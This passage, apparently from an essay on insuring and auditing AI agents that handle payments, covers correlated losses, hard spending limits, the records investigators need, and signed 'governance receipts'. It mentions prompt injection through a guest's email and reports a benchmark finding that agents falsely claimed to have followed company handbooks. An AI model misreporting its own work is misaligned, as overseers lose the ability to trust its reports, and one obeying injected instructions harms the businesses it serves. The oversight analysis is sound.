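Agents that share a model are also harder to insure. If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss and the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $200,000, and the total won't vary wildly. If the shops all rent agents that run on the same model, one faulty update could cause 1,000 claims at once, or $20 million. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second and has to charge for it.

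Hard limits are much easier to price. If the payment company refuses to send more than £2,000 a day on the agent's instructions, the hotel's loss from refunds cannot exceed £730,000 a year. An alarm that stops the agent after three bad days reduces that maximum to £6,000. An insurer can calculate both figures without knowing how often the agent fails. Until insurers have more claims to learn from, premiums will probably reflect these limits better than they reflect the agent's quality.

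### Records for an investigator

After an error, insurers, courts and banks all need to know what happened, because different people may be responsible for the same loss depending on its cause. If a hotel guest who was owed £90 receives £900, a manager may have typed the wrong amount, or a supervisor may have approved £900. The agent may also have misread the manager's instruction, followed an instruction hidden in the guest's email, or issued the refund ten times because it never received a confirmation.

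| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The instruction, in the principal's own words | Whether the request was wrong from the start |
| The mandate, with the limits in force at that moment | Whether the agent had authority to refund £900 |
| Everything the agent read during the task | Whether an email or a web page misled it |
| Each action, with its time and its result | Whether there was one refund of £900 or ten of £90 |
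| Each approval, with the person's name and what the screen displayed | Whether anyone knowingly agreed to £900 |
| The versions of the model, its settings and the company's policy | Whether a recent change caused the error |

A signed mandate can supply the second of these records and part of the fifth, because it preserves what the user approved. The rest have to come from other systems.

An investigator should start with the payment company's list of refunds, not the agent's own report. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of whether agents follow long company rulebooks, found that the agent's report was the least reliable item in the record. Nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

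Detailed logs can mislead too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports an automatic audit of old τ-bench runs, which found that most of them reused the numbers identifying each tool call. An earlier program had used those numbers to match actions with their results, so it paired some completed actions with results from other actions. In the hotel's log, the same fault could attach a "refund failed" message to a refund that went through. Every action needs a unique number, as every payment does.

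Kaul and colleagues' design, in which a service outside the agent permits or refuses each action, addresses the limits and versions. For every decision, the service writes a "governance receipt" containing the action, the outcome, the delegation that the agent relied on, and the exact versions of the owner's rules and the website's description of the action. The agent and the service both sign the receipt and add it to a log that nobody can alter undetected. These records are meant to let an outsider repeat the check later and get the same answer.

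The outsider can repeat the service's decision because the service follows fixed rules, but nobody can reliably repeat the agent's choice, since the same model may cancel a booking in one run and refuse in the next. It is therefore important to save what the agent read at the time. The receipts do not defend against prompt injection, which Kaul and colleagues leave out of scope, so a receipt could correctly record that a refund was within the rules even though a guest's email had tricked the agent into it. The receipts also don't cover actions that bypassed the service.

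When two companies' agents deal with each other, neither company has a complete record of what happened. Reid and colleagues stress that some failures arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls apply. For example, a guest's travel agent may have asked for £900 because of a message that the hotel never logged. The companies can prepare by putting the same reference number on both sets of records and agreeing to exchange them after a dispute.

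The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems may be too short, because a bank customer in the UK or the EU can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A company that deletes its logs after six months could face a claim without the records to answer it. Keeping everything for longer creates a privacy problem, because a full record of what a personal agent read will include its owner's private messages. The amounts, approvals and limits take up little space and reveal much less, so a company can keep those for 13 months or more and delete the messages sooner.
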